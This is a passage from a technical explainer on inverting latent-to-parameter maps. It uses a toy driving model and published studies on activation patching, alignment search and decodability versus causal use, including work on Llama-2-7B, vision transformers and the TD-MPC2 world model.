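The pseudoinverse picks the shortest latent vector that gives the required parameters, measuring length from the average vector. If no row of W is a weighted sum of the others, the formula is

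z = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹θ

In the driving example, W = (0, 0, 10), so WWᵀ = 100 and the reconstructed vector is (0, 0, 0.1)·θ. The forward map recovers θ exactly from this vector, but the model does not use z3, so the car follows at the same distance whatever gap the engineer requests. The vector is also unlike anything the encoder produces for extreme drivers. For θ = 2, its z2 is 0, more than four standard deviations below the average for such drivers.

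The pseudoinverse of the ridge map with λ/n = 1 changes z by (0, 2.76, 0.27) per unit of θ. The car now responds, but too strongly. Its action rises by 1.38 per unit of θ, compared with an average of 0.9 for real drivers. The penalty shrank the weights, so z has to change more to produce the same predicted gap.

The shortest vector also depends on the arbitrary scales of the latent coordinates, so the pseudoinverses of two models that behave identically can give vectors that make the car behave differently.

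An analyst can also use the pseudoinverse to edit an existing driver's vector, by adding Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹(θ_new − Wz) to it. This preserves the vector's component in the null space of W. In the driving example, the edit changes only z3, so it has no effect either.

### Fitting the opposite regression

Instead of inverting the forward map, the analyst can fit a new regression with the parameter as input and the latent coordinates as outputs. With one parameter, the slope for coordinate j is

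bⱼ = Cov(zⱼ, θ) / Var(θ)

With several parameters, the slopes are B = Cov(z, θ)·Cov(θ)⁻¹, where Cov(θ) is the covariance matrix of the parameters. In the driving example, the three components of z have covariances of 0, 1.8 and 0.1 with θ, and θ has variance 1, so z changes by (0, 1.8, 0.1) per unit of θ. Setting θ = 1 gives the average latent vector of drivers with that gap, for which the model's action is 0.9.

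The two methods differ most in z2. The forward regression gives z2 a weight of 0 because z3 already predicts θ exactly. The opposite regression fits each coordinate separately, and z2 rises by 1.8 on average for each unit of θ.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues explained this difference for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). Researchers often trained a classifier to recognise a mental state from many measurement channels, then took large weights as a sign that the corresponding brain regions were involved. Haufe and colleagues warned that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place. They call a model that predicts the mental state from the recordings a backward model, and a model of how the state produces the recordings a forward model, which is the reverse of the terminology used for latent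 vectors.

In the paper's simplest example, one channel records a brain signal s plus a heartbeat d, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers s, so the weights are (1, −1), although the second channel contains none of the signal. The pseudoinverse of this predictor is (0.5, −0.5), which assigns half of the signal to each channel and reverses its sign in the second. If s and d are uncorrelated, regressing the channels on s gives the correct answer, (1, 0).

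In another of their examples, the best possible classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. The informative channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, the uninformative channel 0.04, and their weighted sum 0.92. The uninformative channel improves the result because its noise is correlated with the noise in the informative one and partly cancels it.

Haufe and colleagues prove that an analyst can convert a fitted predictor into the opposite regression without returning to the individual cases. If W now has one column of weights per estimated quantity, the conversion is

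A = Σx · W · Σŝ⁻¹

where Σx is the covariance matrix of the data and Σŝ is that of the predictions. The result equals a least-squares regression of the data on the predictions. They also point out that it differs in general from the pseudoinverse when there are fewer predicted quantities than channels. In the driving example, multiplying the weights (0, 0, 10) by the latent covariance matrix gives (0, 1.8, 0.1), and the variance of the predictions is 1, so A is the same as the separate regression.

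If a least-squares map is imperfect, regressing the latent variables on its predictions gives a vector with the same direction as regressing them on the true parameter, but a different length. The slopes on the predictions are larger by a factor of 1/R² because the predictions have only R² times the variance of the true parameter. For a map from z2 alone, with an R² of 0.81, the slope is 2.22 instead of 1.8. An inverse map that receives true gaps should use 1.8.

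The conversion is now routine in brain research. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it using the covariance of the target, which corresponds to the 1.8 in this example. The study interprets only the size of the results because arbitrary choices, such as how the classes are labelled, can affect their signs. An inverse map needs the correct signs, because a wrong sign would make the car follow more closely when the engineer asks for more room.

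*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) reports the same difference inside image networks. The aim is to find the direction in latent space that represents a concept, such as a band-aid in a photograph of skin. The usual method takes this direction from the weights of a linear classifier, which predicts the label from the latent vector. The opposite regression predicts the latent vector from the label. With yes-or-no labels, the direction it gives is the difference between the average vector with the concept and the average vector without it.

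To find the true direction, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images that differed only in the concept, for example by inserting a timestamp into a photograph, and subtracted one latent vector from the other. They tested all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16 on three datasets. The difference of averages was closer to the true direction than the classifier weights were in every layer, but the classifier weights were better at separating images with and without the concept, so they still recommend the weights for detecting a concept.

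The opposite regression also has weaknesses. It includes everything that varies with the parameter. If drivers who prefer long gaps had mostly driven in bright daylight, the regression would raise z1 along with z2, and a request for a longer gap would also brighten the scene. The regression also predicts an average vector, which may not correspond to any real scene. Suppose a coordinate is +1 for left lane changes and −1 for right ones, and both are equally common at every speed. A regression from speed would set this coordinate to 0, which might decode to a car straddling the lane marking.

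### Predicting a distribution of latent vectors

A network can avoid such averages by predicting a range of latent vectors for each parameter value. In a basic version, it outputs a mean μ(θ) and a standard deviation σ(θ) for each coordinate. Training minimises

(z − μ(θ))² / (2σ(θ)²) + log σ(θ)

added up over all coordinates and cases. Large errors cost less when σ is large, but the logarithm penalises a σ larger than the errors justify. After training, the analyst draws random vectors from the predicted distribution and runs the model on each.

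In the driving example, the correct means are (0, 1.8θ, 0.1θ), the same as in the separate regression, and the standard deviations are 10, 0.87 and 0. The analyst would need to set a small minimum for σ, because the loss for z3 falls without limit as σ approaches 0. For lane changes, the network should output a mixture of at least two Gaussians, one for each direction, because a single Gaussian centred on 0 would still produce many vectors between left and right.

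Deleforge, Forbes and colleagues (2014), in *Hyper-Spectral Image Analysis with Partially-Latent Regression and Spatial Markov Dependencies*, obtained distributions in both directions from one fit. They wanted to estimate physical properties of the Martian surface, such as soil composition, from spectra recorded from orbit. Each spectrum is a long list of numbers, so it corresponds to the latent vector here.

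They first fitted the map from the few physical parameters to the spectrum, using linear pieces that each apply in one region of parameter space. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each parameter value given a new spectrum. Fitting directly from spectra to parameters would have required a covariance matrix for the whole spectrum. By the same reasoning, with 64 latent numbers and two parameters, fitting from parameters to latent numbers requires roughly 130 quantities per linear piece, compared with about 4,200 in the other direction.

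Deleforge and colleagues also added unobserved coordinates to the physical parameters. These represent unmeasured influences on the spectrum, and the fitting procedure infers them from the data. The driving example would need two, one for the brightness u and one for the distraction n.

### ALINet and its inverse network

In *Autoencoding Labeled Interpolator, Inferring Parameters From Image, And Image From Parameters*, Saraertoosi and Broderick (2023) combine an autoencoder, a forward map and an inverse map in a network called ALINet. They built it to speed up work with the Event Horizon Telescope, which observes the surroundings of black holes. Astronomers compare the telescope's data with simulated images. One analysis can require a billion of these images, and simulating each one takes up to a few minutes on a supercomputer.

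ALINet is a variational autoencoder with five latent variables. Its encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each. The image decoder uses the latent variables to rebuild the image, and an added parameter branch uses them to predict five physical parameters.

The five parameters are the black hole's spin, the cosine of the viewing angle, the thickness of the surrounding gas disk relative to its radius, the density of electrons in the disk, and a fraction that describes how fast the gas orbits. Saraertoosi and Broderick rescaled each to run from 0 to 1. They used the same number of latent numbers as parameters so that the encoder would have less capacity to represent anything else.

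The encoder, image decoder and parameter branch train together on the loss

reconstruction error + β·(Gaussian penalty) + α·Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

where yᵢ are the true parameters and ŷᵢ are the branch's predictions. The last term is the addition to the ordinary loss. An image contains far more numbers than the five parameters, so its error would otherwise dominate, and Saraertoosi and Broderick set α to 40,000 to compensate.

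The parameter branch's errors adjust the encoder during training, unlike those of a forward map fitted afterward. This pushes the latent vector to contain the five parameters, so the branch's accuracy can't show what an ordinary autoencoder would have stored.

The inverse map is a separate network, InvNet, which Saraertoosi and Broderick trained afterwards without changing ALINet. For each training image, InvNet receives the physical parameters and learns to predict the means μ and standard deviations σ that the encoder gave. Its loss is

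10·Σ(μ̂ᵢ − μᵢ)² + Σ(log σ̂ᵢ² − log σᵢ²)²

where the hats mark InvNet's predictions. To create an image from chosen parameters, the user runs InvNet and passes its output to ALINet's image decoder.

InvNet outputs a distribution, but its standard deviations describe the encoder's uncertainty about one image, not the variation among images with the same parameters. If different images shared the same parameters, InvNet would learn the average of their means but not their spread. This matters little for the simulated black holes because the five parameters determine the image.

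Saraertoosi and Broderick used 160,000 simulated images for training, 20,000 for validation and 20,000 for testing. When parameters were read from test images, the standard deviation of the error was at most 2.5% for each one. The errors were slightly larger, but still within 2.5%, when they passed the true parameters through InvNet and read them back with the parameter branch. For comparison, they cite errors in the spin of about 5% to 20% in earlier analyses of this type of model. Creating an image takes about a millisecond.

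The InvNet figure is weaker evidence than it may seem. The parameter branch reads the latent vector, not the finished image, so this test runs from parameters to latent vector and back to parameters. The pseudoinverse in the driving example would pass the same test perfectly, even though its vectors have no effect on the car. The evidence for the images is visual. Saraertoosi and Broderick show generated images beside simulated ones, including a series with increasing spin, and the two sets look very similar. The training and test images also came from a grid with ten values of each parameter. That gives only 100,000 combinations, half the number of images, so some test images probably had the same parameters as a training image.

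An inverse map would work less well for the handwritten digits on which Saraertoosi and Broderick first tried ALINet. That version had ten latent numbers but only one parameter, the digit. An inverse network given only the digit would have no information about the slant or thickness of the strokes, so it would probably produce an average style for each digit. The parameter branch also predicted about 6.5 for an image that looked partly like a 4 and partly like a 9.

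### Rebuilding gravitational waves from PCA scores

Grimbergen, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Higher Order Modes from Binary Black Hole mergers with Machine Learning*, used PCA scores as the intermediate vector. When two black holes merge, they emit gravitational waves whose shape depends on the ratio of their masses and on how fast each one spins. Their method computes the wave from these three numbers:

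1. Split the wave into five components, called modes, and each mode into an amplitude and a phase at 2,000 points in time.
2. Use PCA to reduce each amplitude to four scores and each phase to six.
3. Train neural networks to predict the scores from the mass ratio and the two spins.
4. For new values, predict the scores and rebuild the amplitudes and phases with PCA's reconstruction formula.

Three physical parameters determine 50 scores, which determine 20,000 numbers. The simulator produces exactly one wave for each set of parameter values, so the method doesn't have to select among many possible waves.

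The first two phase scores have by far the largest variance, so even a small percentage error in them can spoil the wave. Grimbergen and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to predict these two scores and another to correct its errors.

In a test on 50,000 new waves, the mismatch, which is 0 for two waves of identical shape, had a median of 0.0004 and exceeded 0.01 for almost no wave. Unlike the InvNet figure, the mismatch compares the finished output with the truth. The method computed waves 150 to 250 times faster than the original simulator.

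The networks reproduced some individual modes very poorly when the masses were nearly equal. The amplitude of these modes then approaches zero, and a wave with no amplitude has no definite phase, so the networks had no stable target to learn. The complete wave was still accurate because such weak modes contribute almost nothing to it.

### Invertible networks with leftover coordinates

Another approach is to keep the information that the parameters leave out. An invertible map converts the latent vector into readable parameters plus leftover coordinates, with the same total number of coordinates as before. In the driving example, such a map could be

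(z1, z2, z3) → (θ = 10·z3, r1 = z1, r2 = z2 − 18·z3)

The leftover r1 is the brightness, and the leftover r2 is 0.87n, the distraction's contribution to z2. To change a driver's gap, the analyst replaces θ, keeps r1 and r2, and computes z1 = r1, z2 = r2 + 1.8θ and z3 = 0.1θ. This reconstruction changes the vector by (0, 1.8, 0.1) per unit of θ, as the separate regression does, but also keeps everything else about the driver.

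*A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) applied this idea to trained image networks with a nonlinear map. The map is a network whose layers can each be inverted. The main type of layer leaves one half of the vector, p, unchanged and replaces the other half, q, with q·s(p) + t(p), where small networks compute s and t. Subtracting t(p) and dividing by s(p) recovers q, since p is still available to compute both. Other layers shuffle the coordinates so that every part of the vector eventually changes.

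The network's output consists of groups of coordinates, one for each concept and one residual group for everything else. Esser and colleagues trained the network on pairs of images that share a concept, such as two photographs of the same species. The loss rewards similar values in that concept's group and unrelated values in all the others. It also pushes all the coordinates towards independent Gaussian distributions. To edit an image, the user converts its latent vector into these coordinates, replaces one group and converts the result back into a latent vector.

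Esser and colleagues combined the species group of one animal photograph with the residual group of another. The decoded image showed the first animal's species facing the same way as the second animal. For coloured digits, they divided 64 latent coordinates into groups according to how strongly the latent vectors of each type of pair correlated. They assigned 12 coordinates to the digit and 19 to the colour in an autoencoder, compared with 22 and 11 in a network trained only to recognise digits.

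Unlike friction or a following gap, these groups are not readable parameters. The training pairs contain no numerical values, so the user can copy a colour group from another image but can't enter a particular shade without fitting another map. Correlations in the data can also carry over into edits. In an experiment with faces, Esser and colleagues trained the network without labels and computed a "beard" direction as the average difference between two sets of faces. Adding a beard sometimes also changed the apparent gender.

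Invertibility alone doesn't determine what an edit will do. In the driving example, the analyst could choose z1 and z2 as the leftovers. Together with θ they still determine the whole vector, but changing θ would then change only z3, which the model does not use. Esser and colleagues' requirement that the groups be independent rules out this choice, because z2 is correlated with θ, whereas z2 − 18·z3 is independent of it. The requirement still allows other bad choices. For example, rotating the pair (u, n) by an angle proportional to θ leaves the pair independent of θ, but editing θ would then also mix brightness and distraction.

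An analyst who has only parameter values, and no existing vector, must also find a way to fill in the part of the vector that the parameters don't determine. *LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for two-dimensional plots of high-dimensional data. Ordinary methods for turning a point on such a plot back into data can reach only a fixed surface in the data space. *LCIP* adds a code of 16 numbers for the information that the plot omits, and trains it so that another network can't predict the position on the plot from it. For an empty spot on the plot, the method estimates the code from those of the surrounding data points. The user can then move this code towards that of any chosen example to produce data outside the fixed surface.

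### Features that predict well but do not invert

An analyst can invert a regression by searching for an input that gives the desired prediction, instead of using a formula or a new network. Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, found that such a search can fail even when the regression predicts well. The CLIP model represents both images and text as vectors, which have 768 numbers in the version Asperti mainly used. Asperti applied PCA to the vectors of a collection of human and AI-generated paintings, and the two groups were largely separate on the first two components.

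To find out what these components represent, Asperti fitted regressions from measurable image features to the PCA scores. Scattering features, which measure the strength of patterns at several sizes and orientations and how these patterns combine, predicted the scores best. Asperti then changed each image slightly to move its predicted score on the first component in a chosen direction, and ran CLIP on the changed image to see whether the real score had moved too.

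Many sets of features predicted the scores well but failed this test. With 61 scattering features, a small neural network predicted the first component with an R² of 0.54, and the changed images moved by 0.020 on average. With 265 features, R² rose to 0.60 but the movement fell to 0.015. These averages cover about 1,470 images, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. When Asperti searched directly through CLIP, without any regression, the images moved by 0.079, about four times as far as with the best scattering features.

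A likely reason is that many features vary together in ordinary paintings, so a feature can predict the score just because it tends to appear with whatever CLIP responds to. If the search changes only that feature, the prediction moves but the real score hardly does. The search can also exploit the regression's errors on unusual images. Averaging the predictions of several ridge regressions gave a movement of 0.019, slightly more than any single regression, perhaps because they don't all make the same errors.

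Asperti's regressions predicted latent coordinates from readable features, the reverse of a forward map. A regression fitted in one direction can therefore mislead when used in the other.

### The round-trip test

The round-trip test measures how much of the model's behaviour survives when the parameters replace the latent vector:

1. Run the model on a held-out case and record its latent vector z and its output a.
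2. Obtain the parameters, either from the forward map or from the true values.
3. Compute a new latent vector z′ from these parameters with the inverse map.
4. Run the rest of the model on z′ and record the new output a′.
5. Compute the share of the output's variance that the new outputs restore: 1 − E[(a − a′)²] / Var(a).

The score is 1 if the behaviour returns completely, 0 if the result is only as good as always giving the average output, and negative if it is worse. In the driving example, the original action is a = 0.9θ + 0.436n, with a variance of 1. The table shows the results of using the true gaps in step 2.

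| Inverse map | Change in z per unit of θ | Variance restored |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudoinverse of the least-squares map | (0, 0, 0.1) | 0% |
| Pseudoinverse of the ridge map, λ/n = 1 | (0, 2.76, 0.27) | 58% |
| Separate regression | (0, 1.8, 0.1) | 81% |
| Random draw from the correct distribution | (0, 1.8, 0.1) on average | 62% |
| Invertible map with the driver's own leftovers | (0, 1.8, 0.1) | 100% |

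The random draws reproduce the variety among drivers correctly, but they match each individual driver less closely than the separate regression does because each draw includes a new, unrelated distraction. They are better for generating a realistic population, and the separate regression is better for reproducing a particular driver.

The invertible map scores 100% only because it keeps the original leftovers. To test whether the parameters alone are enough to reconstruct the latent vector, the analyst has to replace the leftovers. Setting them to their averages lowers the score to 81%, and taking them from another randomly chosen driver lowers it to 62%.

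Using the forward map's predictions in step 2 can inflate the score. The ridge map relies mostly on z2, so its predictions contain some of the distraction n. Applying the pseudoinverse to these predictions instead of the true gaps raises the restored variance from 58% to more than 99.9%, because the predicted gap is little more than a rescaled copy of z2, which is all the model needs. The analyst should also run the test with true values whenever they are available. A large difference between the scores suggests that the predictions contain something other than the parameter.

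Comparing the latent vectors directly would be misleading here, because most of what the separate regression fails to recover is brightness, which doesn't affect the action.

With the separate regression, the new action is 0.9θ and the error is 0.436n, which has a variance of 0.19. The missing 19% comes from the distraction, which changes how far the car stays behind but is unrelated to the driver's preference. The forward map does not cause the error, since it decodes θ perfectly. A more flexible inverse map would not help either, because n is independent of θ.

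In a real model, a score of 81% could have other causes, such as an inverse map that is too simple or errors in the parameter values. If PCA shortened the vector first, the discarded components might also have mattered. The analyst can check this by running the model on the PCA reconstruction without going through the parameters. If the score stays at 81% with a more flexible inverse map, accurate parameter values and the full vector, the list of parameters is probably incomplete. In the driving example, adding n to the list would raise the score to 100%.

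## Testing whether the model uses what the map reads

A round-trip test replaces a driver's whole latent vector, so a good score doesn't show which part of the vector mattered. To test whether the model uses a particular parameter, the analyst has to change only the part of the vector that represents it and check whether the output changes as the parameter's meaning implies. The result depends on how the analyst chooses that part. In the driving example, three edits intended to produce the same longer gap have three different effects on the car.

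### From decodable to used

The argument against relying on R² alone is short:

1. A forward map predicts the parameter accurately on held-out cases, so the parameter is decodable.
2. Decodability is a fact about the latent vectors, because it depends only on which vectors occur with which parameter values.
3. Use is a fact about the rest of the model, because it depends on how the output changes when the vector changes.
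4. The same latent vectors can feed a policy that responds to the parameter or a policy that ignores it.
5. Decodability therefore does not establish use.

Suppose an engineer replaces the driving model's rule a = 0.5·z2 with a = 0.05·z1. Every latent vector and every R² stays the same, but the car now responds to brightness and ignores the driver's preferred gap.

People who accept this argument can still disagree about how much evidence a decodable parameter provides. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers that classify bracket sequences under an ambiguous rule. Observational tools, which leave the model's activations unchanged, could predict how the transformers would handle unfamiliar sequences. Kaufmann and colleagues see this as a challenge to the common view that only interventions can explain a model's behaviour. Observation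 may well be enough to forecast what a model will do with new inputs, but an engineer who wants to set the following gap by editing the latent vector needs to know what the edit will do.

A model can also use something that a forward map ignores. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) gives a simple case, in which one brain signal influences a second, and the second influences a person's response. Once the second signal is known, the first adds nothing to a prediction of the response, so a decoder can leave the first out even though it is a cause of the response. In the driving example, the least-squares map similarly gives z2 a weight of 0 because z3 already determines θ, but z2 is the only coordinate that affects the action.

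### Ways to change the vector

In each of the following interventions, the model runs as usual until it has computed z. The analyst then changes z and runs the rest of the model on the result. In the formulas, v is a direction of length 1, and z is measured from the average vector.

Shifting adds a multiple of the direction:

z_new = z + c·v

The analyst usually picks c so that the forward map's prediction changes by the desired amount, which gives the pseudoinverse edit. Repeating the test with shifts of the same length in random directions is useful, because a large enough shift in almost any direction may change the output.

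Swapping, also called activation patching or an interchange intervention, uses two inputs, a base and a source:

z_new = z_base + (v·z_source − v·z_base)·v

The base vector takes the source's value along v and keeps its own values in all perpendicular directions. If v represents the preferred gap, the base driver should now follow at a distance that suits the source driver's preference. The analyst doesn't have to choose c, because the size of the change comes from two real cases.

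Removing a direction, or ablation, sets every case to the average along v:

z_new = z − (v·z)·v

If removing a direction lowers the model's performance, the model needed something along that direction. But removal can't show whether a higher value makes the car drop back or close up, and a model with a second copy of the information may perform just as well without the first. *Much Easier Said than Done* reports that removing the units that linear classifiers rank as most important reduced performance only slightly, and only in some cases.

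The analyst can also learn the direction from the results of interventions. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced this method as distributed alignment search:

1. Write a simple causal model that includes the parameter, and use it to compute the correct output for each base input if its parameter had the source's value.
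2. Choose a rotation of the latent space and let one or more of the rotated coordinates represent the parameter.
3. Rotate the base and source vectors, swap those coordinates, rotate back and run the rest of the network.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring the output closer to the correct one. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Test the rotation on new pairs. The interchange accuracy is the share of swaps that give the correct output.

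A small network shows why the rotation matters. It computes whether two statements are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees to get h1 and h2, and answers "true" if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) become (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) becomes (0.60, 1.28). If h1 alone encoded the first statement, copying h1 from the second case into the first would change the answer to "true". But 0.60 + 0.94 is only 1.54, so the answer remains "false". The network does represent the two statements separately, but each along a direction that combines both units. If the analyst undoes the rotation, swaps the first value and rotates back, the edited vector is exactly that of (1, 1), and the answer changes to "true".

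In a larger test, a network judged whether two pairs of objects matched, meaning that the objects were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Alignment search found directions for the two equality relations with an interchange accuracy of 100%, while a search through groups of individual units reached 60%.

Alignment search can also succeed for the wrong reasons. When Geiger and colleagues applied it to untrained networks, it failed on small ones but could partly control those with very wide hidden layers. An analyst should therefore run the same search on an untrained copy of the model. Even a perfect score doesn't show what a direction represents. In the language model BERT, Geiger and colleagues found a set of directions that seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". These directions could be split almost perfectly into two groups, one for the identity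 of each word, so they represented the two words rather than the relation between them.

### Three edits in the driving example

If a driver's preferred gap θ rises by 1 while brightness and distraction stay the same, the encoder raises z2 by 1.8 and z3 by 0.1, and the action rises by 0.9. An edit meant to raise θ by 1 should have the same effect on average.

The least-squares edit changes only z3, so the action stays the same. This does not show that the model ignores the driver's preference, which still reaches the action through z2. A null result applies only to the direction tested, and another direction for the same parameter may change the action.

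The ridge edit, with λ/n = 1, raises the action by about 1.38. The penalty causes only part of the excess. The rest comes from noise in z2, which, like the penalty, lowers the weight in any map that relies on z2. Even without a penalty, an edit based on a map from z2 alone would raise the action by 1.11. Swapping avoids this problem. Along the same ridge direction, a swap between two drivers whose gaps differ by 1 changes the action by 0.90 on average.

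The separate regression predicts each latent coordinate from θ, and the edit it gives raises the action by exactly 0.9. This edit changes the latent vector by the average difference between drivers whose gaps differ by 1. It works because θ is independent of everything else in the example. If long gaps went with bright light, the edit would also raise z1. A model that responded only to brightness would then make the car drop back, even though the driver's preference had no effect on the model's output. To rule this out, the analyst could include brightness as a second parameter in the regression or collect cases in which brightness and the preferred gap vary independently.

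Alignment search would give yet another answer. If its target is the source driver's own action, it selects z2 alone, because swapping z2 transfers the action exactly, including the effect of the distraction. But z2 predicts θ less well than z3 does, with an R² of 0.81 compared with 1.

### The same comparison in trained networks

Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues compared least squares, ridge regression and alignment search in two trained networks. In their theory, least squares divides by each component's variance, so it can give huge weights to directions with little variance. They wanted to know whether the networks use those directions.

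The smaller network comes from *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024). It is a transformer with four layers and 64-number vectors, trained to predict the next symbol from a process with three hidden states. An observer who sees only the symbols can't be sure of the current state, but can work out the probability of each state. These three probabilities, called the belief state, are all the observer needs to make the best possible prediction. When plotted in a triangle, the belief states form a fractal pattern, and a linear map recovered this pattern from the transformer's vectors. The study did not test whether the transformer uses the directions the map reads.

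Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues fitted their maps to every possible sequence of one to eight symbols, weighted by probability, so there was no sampling noise. They then shifted the transformer's vectors towards 496 target beliefs from each of three starting points. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the transformer's new predictions and the correct predictions for the target belief.

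The other network was Llama-2-7B, with the same birth-year data as before. Each prompt had the form "[name] was born in 19", and the maps read the layer-8 vector at the end of the name. Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues chose this task because Heinzerling and Inui had already found directions that change such answers, so a failure would point to the map rather than to the lack of a usable direction. They swapped one direction at a time between two people, then computed the expected decade from the model's probabilities for the next digit. The intervention loss here is the mean squared difference between that expected decade and the source person's decade.

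| Network | Method | Prediction loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-state process | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Three-state process | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Three-state process | Alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
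| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | Alignment search | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In both networks, the least-squares map predicted best but controlled the output worst. On Llama-2-7B, its intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. For the three-state process, the ridge map's prediction loss was about 42 times the least-squares map's, but its intervention loss was about 1/110 as large. On Llama-2-7B, the direction found by alignment search controlled the answer better than the others, but it predicted birth years with an R² of only about 0.31.

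More held-out testing can't replace an intervention. On Llama-2-7B, the least-squares map did much worse on new names, which would have warned an analyst. For the three-state process, held-out sequences gave no such warning. The least-squares map's loss on them was 0.00043, about eleven times lower than the ridge map's 0.0049, but the transformer did not use the least-squares direction, and intervening along it had almost no effect on the output.

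In the small transformer, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ holds 91.5% of the squared weight in the least-squares map. Variation that small could be mostly rounding error, although Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues did not determine its origin. They also tested whether several ineffective components might work in combination, by running alignment search within the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights in Llama-2-7B and within the top seven in the small transformer. The search found no effective direction in either model.

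Swaps along the least-squares direction in Llama-2-7B also move the vector much less than the others. The standard deviation along this direction is about 0.14, compared with 2.0 along the ridge direction. The swaps are still a fair test of what the model normally uses, since ordinary names differ no more than that along the least-squares direction. They don't show whether a much larger shift would change the answer.

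### How the penalty was chosen, and how much control it gave

The ridge results in the table depend on interventions as well as regression, because Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues fitted ridge maps with about a dozen penalties and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss. In the small transformer, the prediction loss rises with every increase in the penalty, while the intervention loss falls at first and then rises, so choosing by prediction accuracy would have given a different penalty. An analyst who picks a penalty arbitrarily or by cross-validation may therefore get a direction that the model hardly uses.

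Anyone who can run these interventions could also use alignment search directly, but it is more informative that the ridge directions came close to its result. Each candidate direction was fitted only to predict the parameter, and interventions were used only to choose among the candidates. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so an angle of 26 degrees is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Ridge regression also doesn't simply pick the direction with the most variance. On Llama-2-7B, the chosen direction has little overlap with the top principal component, even though the variance along that component is about 6,700 times larger.

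Control over Llama-2-7B was only partial. The ridge direction removed about 48% of the intervention loss, reducing the typical error from 3.7 decades to 2.7. Alignment search removed about 53%, reducing the error to 2.5 decades. Some error would remain even after a perfect swap, because the model hasn't learned everyone's birth year. Part of the information may also lie in other directions or at other positions in the text. The theory shows that least squares is prone to choosing unused directions, but not that ridge regression finds the ones the model uses. The evidence for that comes from these two networks.

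### Mismatches in both directions

The direction found by alignment search in Llama-2-7B had a large effect but predicted the birth year poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both this mismatch and its reverse in a vision transformer trained to count the black shapes in an image, which it did perfectly. The transformer divides the image into patches and computes a vector, called a token, for each patch at each of its twelve layers. An extra token, called CLS, collects information from the whole image and supplies the final count.

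Huang and Chang ran the model on an image with two objects and on a copy with one of them erased. They then copied the remaining object's token from the two-object run into the one-object run. Doing this in the middle layers changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. The object and its position were the same in both images, so the token must have contained some information about the rest of the image. Yet a linear probe could not reliably read the total from object tokens in those layers.

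In the final layers, by contrast, probes read the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but swapping the tokens no longer changed the answer. Probe accuracy on the CLS token also passed 90% by the middle layers, but swapping that token changed the answer only in the final layers. A plausible explanation, which Huang and Chang call preliminary, is that middle layers still read from the object tokens and add to the CLS token, so a swapped object token can affect the answer and a swapped CLS token gets overwritten. On this account, nothing reads the object tokens any more by the final layers.

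The evidence here is stronger for information that is decodable but unused than for information that is used but not decodable. The middle-layer tokens may hold something other than the total. When Huang and Chang copied a rectangle's token from a four-object image into an image with only the rectangle, the answer rose to 2 and never reached 4. A probe for the exact count would do badly on such a token. They also trained the probes, which had 768 inputs and ten possible answers, on only about 750 images, so too little data may explain some of the low accuracy. Neither problem affects the final layers, where the probes succeeded and the swaps failed. The swaps covered 20 pairs of images in a single trained network.

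*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a more extreme case in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model for images and text. One direction had an effect 38 standard deviations above the average for 100 random directions of the same length. But it identified the task, navigation or Boolean logic, only 54% of the time, while random directions averaged 82.5% and a probe on the whole vector was always right. Ranking directions by how well they identify the task would have put the most influential one near the bottom. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* similarly found that several properties of nested brackets were all decodable but differed in their causal roles.

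### A world model of a pendulum

Dynamic models allow a stricter test, because an edit should change a whole predicted trajectory in the right way. Francisco, Deng and colleagues (*Recovered or Memorized?*, 2026) applied such a test to TD-MPC2, a model that plans by predicting its own future latent vectors and has no decoder to reconstruct observations. They trained 35 copies to swing up a pendulum, five for each of seven combinations of settings. The models received the pendulum's state only as 32 numbers computed from it by a fixed random network.

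Since TD-MPC2 has no decoder, Francisco and colleagues fitted an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) from each model's latent vector to these 32 numbers. To choose which part of the vector to edit, they measured how the vector responds to small changes in the pendulum's state, applied PCA to the responses, and kept enough components to cover 99% of the variance. They then replaced the part of the vector along these components with values from another state, let the model predict several steps ahead, and compared the change in its prediction with the change in a simulator.

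The relative error is the length of the difference between the model's response and the true response, divided by the length of the true response. It is 0 for a perfect response and 1 when the edit has no effect.

| Steps ahead | Average relative error across the seven settings |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.84 to 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.29 to 1.61 |
| 25 | 1.73 to 2.27 |

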